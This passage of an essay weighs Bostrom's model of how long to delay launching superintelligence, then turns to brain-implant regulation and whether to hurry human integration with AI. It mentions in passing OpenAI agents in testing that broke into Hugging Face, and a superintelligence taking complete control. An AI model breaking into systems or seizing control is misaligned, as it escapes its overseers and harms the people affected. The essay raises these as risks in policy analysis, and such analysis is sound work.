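| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delays tend to be short. If safety improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. If it improves quickly, researchers soon remove most of the risk, and halving a risk of 2% saves a tenth as many lives as halving one of 20%. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

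But the even death rate shortens the delays. Fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year, not 2.5%, because most deaths come later, as people age. With a realistic rate, the eight months in the table would become several years. The best delay also depends on who is choosing. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year. If the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, she would do best to launch now. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching even earlier, since many of them are old or ill.

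He concludes that in many cases developers should move quickly until they have a system capable enough, then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because they will learn most about its safety by studying the system itself. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. But if premise 4 is right, pausing at that point may be too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and a company with a finished superintelligence would be under enormous pressure to use it. His plan depends on developers safely containing the system while they study it, and their record in 2026 is not encouraging.

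The model is deliberately limited to people who are alive now. If future generations count as much, the loss from extinction includes every life that could have followed, and almost any reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. Bostrom himself calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even someone who rejects that figure could find eight months too short, because most people care what happens to their grandchildren and would give up some years of their own life to protect them.

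Counting years of life has another drawback when the question is control. If a superintelligence took over completely and kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years, like Musk's Labradors, that future would score very well in the simple model. Bostrom's fuller versions adjust for quality of life, so a reader who values self-government could rate it lower. Someone who thought a kept life was worth half as much as a free one would still prefer 1,400 years of it to 40 years of freedom, but not if they thought it was worth only a fiftieth as much.

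### How fast the rules let people integrate

Nobody has set an overall pace for integration, but existing rules already slow its closest forms, such as implants. Regulators approve an implant for a particular group of patients after comparing its benefits with its risks. Someone who can't move or speak has far more to gain from one than a healthy person does, so for now the medical rules keep healthy people from getting implants, although nobody has decided to exclude them.

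This barrier may not prevent enhancement in the United States. Once the FDA has approved a device for one condition, doctors there may generally use it for other purposes, although its maker may not advertise those uses. Enhancement could therefore begin with a willing surgeon and an implant approved for paralysis, without a vote in any legislature. The EU is stricter about some devices sold without a medical purpose. In 2022 it put stimulators that send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull in its highest risk class.

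In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against using the technology on children and young people for anything but treatment, because their brains are still developing. It also warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity, and calls for explicit consent. The standard isn't binding, but governments often draw on such texts when they write laws.

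Some countries and states have binding laws on brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024.

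These laws mostly govern who may collect and keep brain data. They would help with the back doors and unwanted readings that make implants dangerous, but they apply much less to devices that write to the brain and don't cover phone assistants. People are therefore integrating with AI fastest through loose forms, such as everyday reliance on chatbots, and slowest through the closest forms, which regulators already have powers over.

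The best argument for hurrying to integrate with AI is that brain interfaces take a long time to develop. If people wait until they need one to keep up with AI, they will be at least a decade late. But hurrying would help less than this suggests. Suppose an implant tripled the rate at which people could instruct machines and, very generously, that this tripled their ability to direct AI. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings, so if AI's abilities doubled every four months, AI's progress would offset the gain in a little over six months. Slowing AI to a doubling every eight months would help people as much within about a year, without surgery, and would keep helping after that.

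Hurrying also makes mistakes harder to undo. Surgeons can remove an implant that writes to the brain, but they can't reverse the changes it has made to the patient's beliefs. Doctors normally discover such effects by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. If nearly everyone merged with AI within a few years, there would be almost no one left to serve as a comparison group or to notice whether the others had changed.

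None of this is a reason to slow research for people who are ill. A person with ALS often has only a few years to live and may reasonably accept risks that a healthy person shouldn't. Trials with such patients also provide the evidence that anyone else would need, so research can go fast while adoption by healthy people goes slowly. The two are hard to separate in practice, because companies that have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a device will also want to sell it to people who aren't paralysed.
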